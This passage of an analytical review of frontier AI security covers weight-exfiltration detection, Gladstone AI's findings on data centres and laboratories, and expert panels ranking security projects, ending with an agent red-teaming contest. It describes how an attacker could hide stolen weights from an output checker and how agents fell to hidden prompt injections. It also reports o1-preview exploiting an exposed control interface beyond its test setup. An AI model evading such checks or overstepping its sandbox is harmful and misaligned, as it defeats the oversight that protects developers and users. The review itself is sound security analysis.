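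The slowdown is a calculated limit that nobody tested by trying to smuggle weights past the checker. For the prompts in the test, a real thief would probably extract weights more slowly than the limit allows, because repeatedly choosing unlikely tokens looks suspicious. But these were ordinary prompts, and the team acknowledges that an attacker might find others that leave more tokens undetermined. The paper also gives inconsistent false alarm rates, below 1 percent in one place and 0.01 percent in another. For 500-token answers, the first rate means up to five false alarms per answer, and the second means one false alarm in every twenty answers.

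The method also works only if the attacker cannot control the logs, the random selection or the checking server. An attacker who can choose the seeds can hide stolen data in them, and every token will still look correct. The method does not address side channels or distillation. The tests did not cover speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts text for a larger one to check. The checking server would have to reproduce that process too, and some versions of it would give an attacker more room to hide stolen data.

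### What SL5 would cost

Neither the task force nor RAND's summary of its data-centre design estimates what SL5 would cost. In 2024 RAND said only that adequate security for rapidly improving AI would need far more investment than companies were on course to make. Nevo, lead author of RAND's weights study, calls for a national effort in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, which suggests that Nevo does not expect companies to reach SL5 alone.

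The losses in speed and flexibility are clearer. Laboratories increasingly want to train one model across several sites, which requires the sites to exchange huge amounts of data during training. Under the task force's draft, people would have to carry any data above an enclave's outgoing limit between buildings on encrypted storage devices. The task force admits that this may make training across sites impossible, and speculates that sites could instead train separately and swap updates once a day. Researchers inside an enclave could also no longer test a few lines of code and see the result immediately.

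Rinberg and colleagues expect verification to add little to the cost of running a model, since the checking server can be slow and inspects only a sample. The main expense would be keeping a second system independent enough that an intruder in the first could not take it over too. Three of the paper's five co-authors, Rinberg, Karvonen and Reuter, did some of the work while taking part in a research training programme. A fourth, Keri Warr, works at Anthropic, which has its own model weights to protect.

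### What a prototype can prove

A prototype could settle some of the questions about SL5 quickly. Engineers can measure whether a bandwidth limiter or data diode works, and they can give a red team full control of the servers behind it. They could test output checking the same way, by paying attackers to smuggle a file of known size out of a working service while real customers use it. This would measure how much output checking slows attackers, instead of relying on a calculation, and show how many false alarms a security team has to handle.

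Formal proofs give stronger assurance than tests but cover less. A proof that a protocol never releases the weights assumes that the chips run the protocol as designed. It does not rule out theft by a supplier who altered the chips or a technician who walks out with a disk.

Rules for staff are the hardest part of these designs to test in advance. A red team can try to bribe an employee, but only long operation against real attackers would show whether managers still enforce the two-person rule after months of missed deadlines.

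Laboratories cannot wait for such evidence if they want to meet the task force's timetable. OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, and secure buildings and chips take years to plan. A laboratory that wants SL5 by then must commit to a design that no state is known to have attacked.

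## Gladstone AI's investigation of laboratories and data centres

Gladstone AI tried to find out how well existing laboratories and data centres would withstand the kind of state attackers SL5 aims to stop. Its first large report, *Defense in Depth*, was published in March 2024 and was mainly about regulation. The US State Department paid $250,000 for it, according to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, which describes Gladstone as a four-person company that briefs government employees on AI. Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) spent thirteen months on the report and spoke to more than 200 people in governments, cloud companies and frontier laboratories. They warned that someone might use advanced AI as a weapon, perhaps after stealing it from a badly secured American laboratory, and that developers might lose control of it.

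Gladstone AI proposed export controls, a new agency to license AI development and, eventually, international law. In the full report, it also recommended that Congress outlaw training AI models above a set amount of computing power. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told TIME that the government was "extremely unlikely" to agree. David Bader, a data scientist interviewed in TheStreet's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024), saw "a lot of hype" alongside real threats.

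### Twelve months of interviews and a tour

A year later, in *America's Superintelligence Project*, the brothers who run Gladstone asked what a government-backed effort to build superintelligence would need (Harris and Harris, 2025). They define superintelligence as AI that is significantly more capable than humans at all tasks. Their main concern was that the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) would steal or sabotage the work.

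Gladstone AI interviewed more than 100 specialists over twelve months, including laboratory researchers and executives, former state hackers, data-centre builders and constitutional lawyers. In November 2024 its investigators toured a data centre with intelligence professionals and former members of the most elite US special-forces units. The report's introduction mentions visits to more than one data centre, but the report describes only this one. TIME reporter Billy Perrigo, who saw the report before its release, also describes only this visit in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*.

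Most of the interviewees are anonymous. Harris and Harris don't explain how they chose them. They also don't state how many they interviewed from each group, although RAND gave such numbers for its study of model weights. The brothers replaced the most sensitive passages with asterisks and randomised the length of each gap so that readers cannot guess the missing words.

### Physical attack

The report's best evidence comes from the data-centre tour, where the visitors found security uneven. The operator made it hard to photograph the server halls but left something else easy, and the report redacts what it was. One former member of the special forces estimated that a strike costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component of the facility, which was worth about $2 billion. When the visitors asked how long repairs would take, the site's head of security answered, "A year? Six months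 at least."

This estimate is fairly credible because the cost comes from someone who has run such operations and the repair time from someone who knows the building. But nobody carried out the attack, and readers cannot judge the method. In *Securing Superintelligence*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Edouard Harris said the weaknesses were basically universal across data centres, which is a broad conclusion to draw from one detailed tour and some interviews. Iran's drone strikes on Amazon's data centres in March 2026 confirmed that a state would attack such buildings, but did not test the $20,000 figure.

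Harris and Harris say that simple additions would block the cheapest versions of the attack. They want people with experience of sabotage to test new data centres at the design stage, starting with prototypes of one to eight chips. They aim to make attacks difficult enough that the United States could identify the attacker and threaten retaliation, though they don't expect to make a site impregnable.

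### Hardware and software supply chains

The hardware findings combine public market data with inference. Most transformer substations contain Chinese-made components, which a saboteur could exploit. A single Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes 70 percent of the world's baseboard management controllers, which can reprogram servers. Harris and Harris expect that China is already targeting ASPEED, but they cite no case in which it has succeeded. They also call TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most AI chips, "likely heavily infiltrated". Their main evidence is lawsuits from 2003 and 2004 in which TSMC accused former employees of taking its technology to a Chinese competitor.

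Data-centre operators told Gladstone AI that some parts have no supplier outside China. Gladstone predicts that deliveries will slow as China quietly keeps parts for its own projects, and says that such delays will be a sign of this policy. But it also expects the delays to look like ordinary shortages, so a slow delivery would not show whether China was withholding parts.

A former intelligence official told the brothers that the only guaranteed defence was to control every component from mine to installation. That would take years, so they recommend starting now with transformers, power supplies, cooling equipment and an American alternative to ASPEED's controllers.

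The software evidence comes mostly from former state hackers. One said that several software libraries used by leading laboratories had been compromised, either by foreign intelligence services or by accident, but the report does not name the libraries. Harris and Harris infer that hostile states almost certainly hold zero-days in this software too. They want the military's software approval process to cover the libraries that laboratories use, and to have enough staff to keep up with research.

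### Side channels

The brothers watched a live demonstration in which an attacker worked out the architecture of a small AI model from its hardware's power use alone. They also consider it "plausible" that some states can copy weights directly through side channels. Many of RAND's experts thought the weights were too large to copy this way. The demonstration does not settle the disagreement, because describing a model's architecture takes far less data than its weights do. The passage that should support the brothers' claim about copying weights is redacted.

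Defences include shielding and extra space between the servers and the walls, which operators must plan before construction. A security expert who works with frontier laboratories told Harris and Harris that reaching SL4 would take at least 18 months to two years, and that SL5 would almost certainly require new buildings.

The brothers also criticise RAND's security levels for covering only theft. They argue that if a state destroyed a laboratory's most secure data centre during an AI race, the laboratory would have to either stop work or move the model somewhere it would be easier to steal. This is a good reason to plan for sabotage and theft together, although a laboratory that was not racing could keep a copy of the weights safe and wait.

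### Energy supply

Energy specialists told Harris and Harris that large gas plants take five to seven years to set up but could be ready in just over two without permit and supply delays. The brothers therefore recommend exempting secure AI sites from some environmental reviews, limiting lawsuits, and accepting higher carbon emissions in the short term. Energy Department officials told them that no site could get more than 1 gigawatt within a couple of years, but gas turbine installers said 3 to 5 gigawatts was possible.

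Gladstone AI's most serious allegation about energy is that Chinese entities secretly fund American environmental groups to delay data centres with lawsuits. Former counterintelligence and special-operations personnel told Gladstone this, but the report identifies no lawsuit that China paid for.

Later reports concern a different activity, online propaganda. *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate* (Rosen, 2026) describes OpenAI's discovery that actors in China had used its models to try to influence the American debate over AI. But OpenAI did not find that the operation had shifted public opinion, according to *China Didn't Make Americans Hate Data Centers* (2026). The propaganda makes it more likely that China is interested in the subject, but it doesn't show that China funded any litigation.

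### Personnel and laboratory culture

A senior researcher at one laboratory told Harris and Harris that well over half of frontier researchers were born abroad and that "a pretty high portion" were Chinese nationals. Former officials said that Chinese intelligence pressures people of Chinese ethnicity, including some US citizens, through relatives in China. They said it first limits the relatives' medical care or careers and later threatens prison.

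The most vivid example is a story about a power cut at Berkeley, during which Chinese students in one dormitory reportedly panicked because they could not make a compulsory check-in with their handlers. The dormitory's resident assistant told American counterintelligence staff, and a former national security executive told the brothers. The brothers therefore heard it at least third-hand, and even if it is accurate, it concerns students, not AI researchers.

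The brothers themselves received updates through careless talk about laboratories' confidential training runs as early as 2020, when they were independent researchers. They report that insiders believe some algorithmic insights could make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain such an insight to another in ten minutes.

Gladstone AI's most specific account of poor cybersecurity came from a former OpenAI researcher. The researcher knew of one flaw that gave access to the weights of the company's most valuable model, and another that would have let any employee copy weights out undetected. Staff had recorded the second in internal documents and chat channels, but both remained open for months. The researcher did not know whether OpenAI had since fixed them. An OpenAI spokesperson neither confirmed nor denied that the flaws existed, telling Perrigo that it was not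 entirely clear what the claims referred to and that they appeared outdated.

Harris and Harris blame a culture that values speed over security, though their sources said protection had improved somewhat over the previous year. They recommend regular intelligence briefings for laboratories, help from the National Security Agency, and tools that make secure research less frustrating. For staff on a national project, they propose continuous monitoring and a faster vetting process than the government's.

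### Control of the AI itself

The report counts AI that escapes its developers' control as a security problem. In a test that OpenAI documented publicly, its o1-preview model found that the software it was supposed to attack had not started. It scanned the network, found a control interface that the testers had left exposed, and used it to obtain the answer. Anonymous researchers described other cases, including a model that got much further in a breakout test than its developers expected.

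Harris and Harris also asked 12 current or former frontier researchers about superintelligence. Typical estimates of the chance of losing control ranged from 10 to 80 percent. These estimates show that the researchers were worried, but they do not measure the risk, because they vary widely and come from a small group the brothers chose.

The brothers conclude that security and control cannot be separated, because a foreign state that tampered with training data could plant a backdoor in a model that otherwise follows instructions. They recommend containment measures, a dedicated official who reports to the project's leaders, and a rule that no one may be alone when using a dangerously persuasive model.

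### "Almost certainly CCP-penetrated"

The report's strongest claim is that all American frontier laboratories are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated". This rests mainly on the judgement of one former defence official with long counterintelligence experience. Harris and Harris also cite public cases in which Chinese hackers sent deceptive emails to OpenAI staff, a former Google engineer stole AI trade secrets, and state-backed hackers obtained a Microsoft key that gave access to customers' data. These cases show motive and skill, but they do not cover every laboratory. The report also does not define "penetrated", which could mean anything from one employee who passes on information to continuous access to the model weights.

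A claim about all the laboratories also needs more support than a claim about any one of them. If each of five laboratories had a 90 percent chance of being penetrated, and the chances were independent, the chance that all five were penetrated would be only 59 percent (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). The true figure could be higher, because the laboratories face the same attacker and share many weaknesses, which links their chances. The claim remains unproven, but it is a sensible planning assumption, since a laboratory that wrongly assumes it is safe has more to lose than one that wrongly assumes it has been penetrated.

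The second claim is that nation-states were "regularly" stealing leading models' weights, according to insiders. It comes from Gladstone's earlier investigation, which ran from 2022 to early 2024. Harris and Harris do not say which models were taken, when, or how the insiders knew. Their report links to an article in The Washington Times (2024), in which Edouard Harris says that the "stuff" American laboratories develop is "just being stolen on a routine basis". Harris is the article's source for the thefts, and it does not mention stolen weights.

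One insider told the brothers of a joke that the insider's employer was the leading Chinese AI laboratory, because all its work was "probably" being spied on. The word "probably" suggests suspicion rather than knowledge of a particular theft. The brothers also told Perrigo that they had learned of one attack on a top American company's AI data centre in which attackers stole intellectual property, but they did not say whether this included weights. No publicly known case confirms that weights are regularly stolen.

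The claim could still be true, since a theft can go unnoticed or unreported. The brothers rightly reject one security official's argument, reported in The Washington Times, that China could not have stolen a laboratory's work because no Chinese model had matched it. A thief might keep the model secret. But the same secrecy means that readers have to rely on the judgement of the brothers and of sources they cannot question.

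### A secured national project

The idea of a government-backed race to superintelligence was not Gladstone's. In November 2024 a congressional commission on China called for a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025) also proposed "moonshot" programmes modelled on it. Harris and Harris describe what such a project would need:

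- **Sites:** new data centres in remote areas, with security designed in from the start.
- **Management:** a partnership in which the Energy Department would probably supervise and private laboratories would do the daily work.
- **Money:** private investors would pay for more capable AI and share the profits from models the project could sell safely. The government would pay for security, control and oversight. The total would probably be well over $300 billion a year.
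- **Command:** several people would have to approve major decisions, as with nuclear weapons, and officials would talk directly to researchers instead of relying on their managers.

The brothers' plan is to slow China's progress first, then secure American laboratories, and only then speed up research, because faster American research also helps China until the laboratories are secure. An offensive counterintelligence team would look for spies inside and outside the project and disrupt rival efforts. Most details of how it would do this are redacted.

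The brothers say they take no position on whether the United States should start such a project. On The Cognitive Revolution, Edouard Harris called the report "a bit of a Rorschach test" and said most of its security measures made sense with or without a national project. But their neutrality is hard to find in the report, which warns that time to start is running out and that construction may have to begin within months.

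### Suspicion of staff by nationality

The main objection to the personnel findings is that they cast suspicion on thousands of people because of their nationality or ancestry. Many laboratories also depend on these people. On the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Jeremie Harris raised the wartime internment of Japanese Americans as the extreme to which such arguments can lead. The host, Nathan Labenz, added that a project that kept its staff on site and monitored their calls would start to resemble the Chinese system it was meant to defeat.

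The brothers reply that Chinese people are the main victims of this coercion, that Chinese researchers have made invaluable contributions, and that the pressure is real even if people dislike discussing it. They want to vet foreign researchers and hire those who pass, partly by expanding a programme that US national laboratories already use.

Gladstone's evidence supports protecting people from coercion better than treating ancestry as a sign of disloyalty. If 300 employees of a laboratory had relatives in China and three of them passed on secrets, a rule excluding all 300 would remove 297 innocent people and still miss every spy without Chinese relatives. Edouard Harris mentioned Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who stole secrets from the Manhattan Project for the Soviet Union despite the project's surveillance. Fuchs spied out of conviction, so a search for Russian relatives would not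 have found him. Limits on who can copy weights or see secrets protect against spies of any background.

### The risk of an arms race

A national project might provoke the attacks it was meant to prevent. Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang and Dan Hendrycks argued in March 2025 that an American bid for exclusive control could lead China to retaliate fiercely, perhaps with a cyberattack, according to Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'*. *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* objects that the congressional commission had only "threadbare evidence" for its proposal. Labenz concluded from Gladstone's report that if a secure project requires so much, governments should try to cooperate instead.

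Harris and Harris answer that private companies are already racing to build what they describe as a superweapon, so China has reason to interfere whatever Washington does. No national security professional they spoke to took cooperation with China or Russia seriously, and the chips that would let each side check the other's compliance are years away. On the podcast, though, Edouard Harris supported spending a few billion dollars to develop such checks.

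The answer shows that leaving AI to companies is also dangerous, but it does not show that a national project would be less dangerous. An announced government programme with a mission to disrupt China's laboratories would give China a clearer reason to attack than a company's product launch would. The security measures do not depend on accepting that mission.

### The brothers' commercial position

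Gladstone sells advice on AI to the government, and its reports recommend that the government do more about AI. TIME pointed out in 2024 that the first report called for heavy spending on educating officials, which is Gladstone's own business. The second repeatedly offers further briefings on its redacted findings. The brothers replied in 2024 that they had run a start-up in Silicon Valley and had the industry's interests at heart, even though their proposals would disrupt it. Edouard Harris said on the podcast that they also publish so that specialists can point to a specific claim and correct it. Specialists can do this with the published figures on chips and power, but not with the redacted attacks. Gladstone's commercial interest therefore matters more here than it would in a report whose evidence readers could check, though it doesn't make the findings wrong.

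### How companies and the press responded

In 2024 Google DeepMind told The Washington Times that it took security seriously, while OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond. The State Department called Gladstone's work one of many sources it might use. In 2025 the White House did not answer Perrigo's questions, although the brothers said an unredacted copy had circulated there. Greg Allen, who had doubted the 2024 proposals, was more supportive this time. He pointed out that criminal gangs had already stolen intellectual property from Nvidia and that Chinese intelligence was far more capable.

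Other outlets mostly repeated TIME's account. Raw Story's *'Brutal gut-punch': Report details new national security threat posed by China* called the 2025 report "government-sponsored", which TIME had not said. War on the Rocks (2025) praised the report's "extraordinary inside access" and compared laboratories' security to Swiss cheese. *US AI Datacenters Face Chinese Espionage and Sabotage Risks*, an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, recorded the story as an "AI incident" that had already caused harm. All five articles it listed appear to derive from TIME's. The monitor classed TIME's own article as describing only a possible future harm, but classed a copy of it on another website as evidence of actual harm.

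## Expert panels that rank security priorities

Gladstone did not explain how it chose its sources, so readers cannot tell how widely other specialists share their views. In an expert panel, the organisers ask everyone to score the same list on the same scale, then publish the scores. Gekker and colleagues did this for *AI Security Priorities*, which Irregular, RAND and several other organisations produced in 2026. Their panel scored 68 projects that might improve AI security.

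The panels rank remedies rather than vulnerabilities, so their lists can omit a serious weakness because nobody proposed a good project to address it. A project that addresses a minor weakness can also rank high because it is cheap.

### How the panel worked

The study had four stages:

1. Researchers from Irregular and RAND invited 30 people to an interview, and five accepted. From these conversations the researchers drew up a list of 60 possible projects.
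2. Fourteen people attended a workshop: seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. They suggested more projects, and the researchers merged duplicates. Each participant then rated the projects from 1 to 5 for importance, skipping any they wished, before discussing their reasons in small groups.
3. Seven other specialists, from about 20 invited, scored the effort each project would take. Effort included organisational difficulty and the need for coordination as well as money.
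4. Two researchers searched public sources from roughly the past five years and counted the existing efforts aimed at each project. They left out student work, hackathon demonstrations and proposals that nobody had put into practice.

The team then found specialists to write two or three pages on each of 18 leading areas. The panel had scored only short descriptions, such as "create specifications for a top-tier AI security red-teaming effort", so its ratings are not endorsements of the detailed plans the specialists wrote afterwards.

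### The two top tens

| Rank | Most important | Score | Most cost-effective | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | National strategy to deter attacks on AI | 46.89 | Online hub of AI security resources | 2.29 |
| 2 | Sharing information about threats and incidents | 46.75 | Specifications for top-tier red-teaming | 1.27 |
| 3 | Permission systems for AI agents | 46.00 | Plans for responding to incidents | 1.00 |
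| 4 | Confidential computing | 42.73 | Risk management framework for agents | 0.84 |
| 5 | Research on AI that writes more secure code | 41.00 | Threat models of AI attacking its own host | 0.65 |
| 6 | Public-private partnerships | 38.50 | Sharing information about threats and incidents | 0.59 |
| 7 | Protocols for auditing AI companies and systems | 36.83 | AI security standards | 0.54 |
| 8 | Tamper-proof module for model weights | 35.54 | Analysis of how AI's cyber abilities affect society | 0.53 |
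| 9 | Mathematical proofs of security properties | 35.20 | Standard terminology | 0.51 |
| 10 | Risk management framework for agents | 33.14 | Government background checks for sensitive staff | 0.48 |

Information sharing combines three of the original projects, so its two scores come from different projects. Auditing protocols had the second-highest cost-effectiveness score of all, 1.74, but the team left them off the second list, apparently because they were already on the first. However, it kept the risk management framework for agents on both.

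Many of the projects on the first list need government action or years of engineering. Under the deterrence strategy, the United States would decide in advance how to respond, for instance with sanctions, if a foreign state stole model weights or sabotaged a data centre. Most of the strategy would be classified, but a short public statement would warn other states. The government can usually identify an attacker but often cannot prove it in public, so the strategy would have to cover cases where the attacker's identity is disputed. Announcing that laboratories are strategic assets might also advertise them as targets.

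If an agent has to ask a person for permission before every risky step, that person soon gets tired and approves everything. Having a second agent check the first is a weak substitute, because models trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes and be vulnerable to the same manipulation. Part of the proposed solution is to give each agent a temporary identity with only the permissions its current task requires.

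According to the estimates in the section on partnerships, a laboratory could reach RAND's security level SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with private money, while SL5 would take at least five years and need government help. Starting from 2026, a laboratory would therefore reach SL5 in 2031 or later, at least two years after the SL5 Task Force's target.

The second list has more projects that a small organisation could start. One person or a small team could run the resource hub, at least at first. Incident plans would settle who may cut off customers, stop retraining or return to an earlier copy of a model, so nobody has to work this out during an attack.

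The red-teaming specifications would be hard to apply because no commercial service can fully imitate an OC5 attacker. The paper therefore proposes giving testers a head start, such as an employee's login, access that simulates a zero-day, or entry to the building. Its example deadlines are two weeks to fix urgent flaws and four weeks for high-priority ones, with a second test to confirm the fixes work.

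### A rating of 5 counts ten times as much as a 4

Gekker and colleagues did not average the importance ratings directly. They first converted them to a steeper scale, which they based on the descriptions that participants had seen beside each number:

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converted value | −10 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 |

If seven people rate a project 4 and three rate it 5, the ordinary average is 4.3. Converting each 4 to 10 points and each 5 to 100 gives an average of (7 × 10 + 3 × 100) ÷ 10 = 37, with the three 5s supplying 300 of the 370 points. There is a good argument for a scale like this, since the best projects may well be many times more valuable than decent ones, and an ordinary average would hide that difference. However, a few enthusiasts can decide the ranking.

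The published figures are precise enough to reconstruct some of the votes. The deterrence strategy's average of 46.89 is possible on a panel of 14 or fewer only if nine people rated it and gave it four 5s, two 4s, two 3s and one 2, for an ordinary average of exactly 4. Confidential computing probably received four 5s and seven 4s, an ordinary average of about 4.4. The deterrence strategy still ranked first because four 5s carry more weight among nine votes than among eleven. If one of the four people who gave it a 5 had given it a 4, it would have dropped to seventh among the original projects.

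### What decides cost-effectiveness

The formula for the second list is:

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The "+ 1" stands for a possible new project. The formula assumes that this project would contribute a tenth of the value if nine groups already work on the problem, and all of it if none do.

Gekker and colleagues publish neither the effort scores nor the counts of existing efforts. But dividing a project's importance by its cost-effectiveness gives the number they divided by:

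| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness | Implied divisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource hub | 8.75 | 2.29 | 4 |
| Auditing protocols | 36.83 | 1.74 | 21 |
| Risk management framework for agents | 33.14 | 0.84 | 39 |
| Deterrence strategy | 46.89 | 0.18 | about 260 |
| Permission systems for agents | 46.00 | 0.03 | about 1,500 |
| Confidential computing | 42.73 | 0.02 | about 2,100 |

The largest divisors are approximate because the published scores have only two decimal places. Across the 20 projects with published figures, importance varies about fivefold, while the divisor varies several hundredfold. The second list therefore mainly ranks the projects by how easy and how neglected they are. The team says the counts of existing efforts had the least influence of the three factors. If that is true of this list, the seven people who scored effort had the most influence on it.

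The hub's first place is especially fragile because it depends on one vote. Its published average and spread fit only one set of votes: one 5, one 4, five 3s, four 2s and one 1. The ordinary average of these votes is 2.75, below the middle of the scale, and the single 5 supplied 100 of the hub's 105 points. If that panelist had given it a 4, its cost-effectiveness would have been about 0.33, and it would have ranked eleventh at best. A hub may still be worth building because it costs so little, but the votes only weakly support the idea that it matters much.

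The counts of existing efforts are also probably incomplete, because companies and governments keep much of their security work secret. This would make areas with a lot of secret work look more neglected than they are. The counts also depend on how broadly the team defined each project, since more groups will already be working on a broad one. Nor do the counts show how much another group would help. A tenth team trying to break a new kind of secure chip might find a flaw that the others missed, but a tenth glossary of AI security terms would probably only add confusion.

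The first list is a better starting point for a government, though a funder with a small budget can still use the second as a source of ideas. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* similarly distinguishes foundational work, such as shared resources, from larger tasks that no single organisation can take on.

### Where the panel disagreed

Standard deviation measures how far ratings typically fall from their average. On a scale of 1 to 5, its maximum is about 2, reached when half the panel chooses 1 and the other half chooses 5. For ratings of the 68 projects' importance, it ranged from 0.50 to 1.34 and averaged 0.89, so participants commonly differed by a point or more. The conversion magnifies such differences, putting ratings of 4 and 5 at 90 points apart.

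Gekker and colleagues published figures for these projects, among others:

| Most disagreement | Standard deviation | Least disagreement | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming specifications | 1.22 | Confidential computing | 0.52 |
| Government background checks | 1.13 | Sharing government intelligence with laboratories | 0.67 |
| Deterrence strategy | 1.12 | Plans for responding to incidents | 0.69 |
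| Auditing protocols | 1.10 | Mathematical proofs of security | 0.71 |
| Resource hub | 1.06 | Partnerships; permission systems | 0.75 |

Both first-place projects are in the left-hand column. The paper does not record the arguments on each side. Participants might have disagreed about the danger, whether the project would reduce it, or what the short description meant. For example, "background checks" could mean a few extra questions about foreign contacts or a full government clearance with a polygraph test, and someone could reasonably support one and oppose the other.

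The panel's firmest result is probably its agreement on confidential computing, which ranks fourth for importance. No panelist seems to have scored it below 4, and RAND's interviewees had overwhelmingly backed it two years earlier.

### A small panel, and companies with something to sell

The organisers found participants through their professional networks, and only one in six people they invited to interviews accepted. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that this may have biased the sample. The same community that invited the participants also wrote the initial list, so ideas unpopular in that community had less chance of reaching a vote.

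Commercial interests are a separate worry. Three of the 12 authors work for Irregular, including two founders who own shares in it. Irregular (2025) announced annual revenue in the millions of dollars. The paper's disclosure statement lists four recommendations that match what Irregular sells: red-teaming specifications, auditing protocols, partnerships and standards. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, a start-up that makes tools for monitoring agents, and the statement links its business to permission systems, mathematical proofs and the risk management framework. Together these are seven of the 18 areas.

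Importance ratings came from the workshop and effort ratings from the seven scorers, so Irregular's staff did not simply choose the top-ranked areas. But they helped design the interviews and the workshop, co-wrote some of the sections and reviewed all of them. Small decisions in such work can change the results. If the researchers had found three existing efforts in an area instead of one, its divisor would have doubled, halving its cost-effectiveness.

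Some of the evidence counts against self-interest as a full explanation. The panel gave red-teaming specifications an importance score of 18.00, far below the top ten. The section on auditing recommends keeping audits separate from advisory work, which would limit firms that sell both. It also calls for research into whether companies that do well in audits have fewer security incidents.

RAND had the paper reviewed by people with no financial interest in the organisations it might affect, and gave them the full disclosure statement before they started. It asked them whether the interviews, the workshop or the scoring could systematically favour the authors with commercial interests, and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. Telling reviewers about these interests is a useful safeguard because it makes them more likely to notice a problem. However, RAND was overseeing the review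 of a paper that its own staff had co-written and that suggests RAND as a neutral convener for new standards. The review also could not make 14 people representative of the whole field. Publishing the effort scores and the list of existing efforts would let outsiders check the part of the method that is now hardest to judge.

### A wider survey of researchers

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked more people a similar question in *Expert Survey*, conducted for IAPS between December 2024 and March 2025. They invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security, and about one in ten took part.

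| | Gekker and colleagues | O'Brien and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 14 for importance, 7 for effort | 53 |
| Recruitment | Professional networks | Mainly authors of research in each area |
| Who rated what | Participants could rate every project | Respondents chose fields they knew |
| Subjects | Technical and policy projects | Technical research only |
| Scoring | Converted importance divided by effort and existing work | Importance multiplied by tractability |

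Respondents rated each area's *importance* and *tractability* from 1 to 5. Importance measured how strongly they agreed that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. Tractability measured whether they thought an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Multiplying the two averages gave each area a "promise" score of up to 25. The two averages varied by similar amounts, so neither could dominate the ranking as the divisor did in the later study.

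The five most promising areas were:

- Predicting which new abilities will appear as models grow (21.25).
- Testing whether models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (20.22).
- Testing for deception, scheming and related behaviour (20.19).
- Monitoring AI agents (19.70).
- Testing models' hacking abilities (19.13).

Most of these concern what a model might do, not what an attacker might do to it. Areas closer to the subject of the other assessments did worse, usually because respondents doubted that $10 million would achieve much:

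| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Rank out of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security among interacting agents | 4.57 | 4.00 | 8 |
| Confidential computing | 4.57 | 3.43 | 23 |
| Protecting weights and encryption keys | 4.50 | 3.25 | 31 |
| Data-centre security | 4.14 | 3.43 | 34 |
| Supply-chain security | 4.57 | 3.00 | 41 |
| Access control | 4.75 | 2.75 | 44 |
| Defence against jailbreaks and prompt injection | 3.75 | 3.25 | 51 |
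| Preventing the copying of a model through its answers | 3.00 | 2.67 | 73 |

Only 76 areas have a rank because the other 29 received too few ratings. Even the ranked areas received few. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and all three gave it a 5. If one of them had given it a 3, the area would have dropped to sixth. The published top 15 should contain only areas that averaged at least 4 for both importance and tractability, but two fall short on tractability.

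The survey by O'Brien and colleagues may also be biased, but in a different way. They recruited mainly people who had published in the areas on the list, and wanted the results to guide funders, so many respondents may have been judging how much their own field deserved more money. Nobody can check this because the survey was anonymous. Of those who gave their background, 84 percent named machine learning or computer science as their main expertise, and only one respondent worked mainly for a government, so the survey had little input from people who deal with foreign intelligence services.

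The seven raters were sharply divided on data-centre security. The standard deviation of their ratings of its importance was about 1.5, higher than for any of the 68 projects in the later workshop. Respondents also disagreed strongly about tamper-proofing and building monitoring into hardware. They agreed most about testing and monitoring models, perhaps because tests have clearer goals or because most respondents understood tests better than buildings and chips.

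The two panels' policy findings cannot be checked against each other, because the survey left out subjects such as deterrence and information sharing. The panels agree more clearly on engineering, where both rated confidential computing as highly important but hard to advance. The survey found the same for access control and supply chains. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that funders should start with tests and monitoring tools, which need less than $10 million, and build larger programmes for infrastructure security over two to five years. Low tractability in their survey means that a small grant would not solve a problem, so governments and large companies should not treat a low rank as a reason to neglect it.

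*Prioritization of risks from artificial intelligence* draws on a much larger panel of 272 experts, questioned in three rounds in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which repeated rounds make it clearer where experts agree, and asked about 24 risks rather than remedies. According to MIT Sloan, the experts considered one future in which organisations carry on as they are and another in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Comparing the two shows how much the experts expect such efforts to help, which neither of the smaller panels measured. But the study covers AI's dangers to society as a whole and identifies vulnerable sectors such as finance and national security, so a laboratory cannot use it to decide whether to fix its access controls or its supply chain first.

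## Attack experiments on models and agents

Attack experiments measure how often actual attempts succeed, which expert panels do not. The experiments below test models' own vulnerability to jailbreaks, prompt injection and data poisoning.

### A contest with 1.8 million attempts

In March and April 2025 the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, held what was then the largest public contest to make AI agents break their own rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives the results. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes. The agents ran on 22 frontier models, whose names the organisers hid, and worked in 44 simulated scenarios. In one, a shopping assistant had information showing that its user was 14 and had to refuse to buy a gun.

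Participants made about 1.8 million attack attempts and caused more than 62,000 rule violations. Every model broke its rules repeatedly. Attacks hidden in material the agent read, such as a log file, worked 27.1 percent of the time, compared with 5.7 percent for attacks typed directly into the chat. Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that the participants had not attacked. Within 10 to 100 tries, most models had broken their rules in nearly every scenario.

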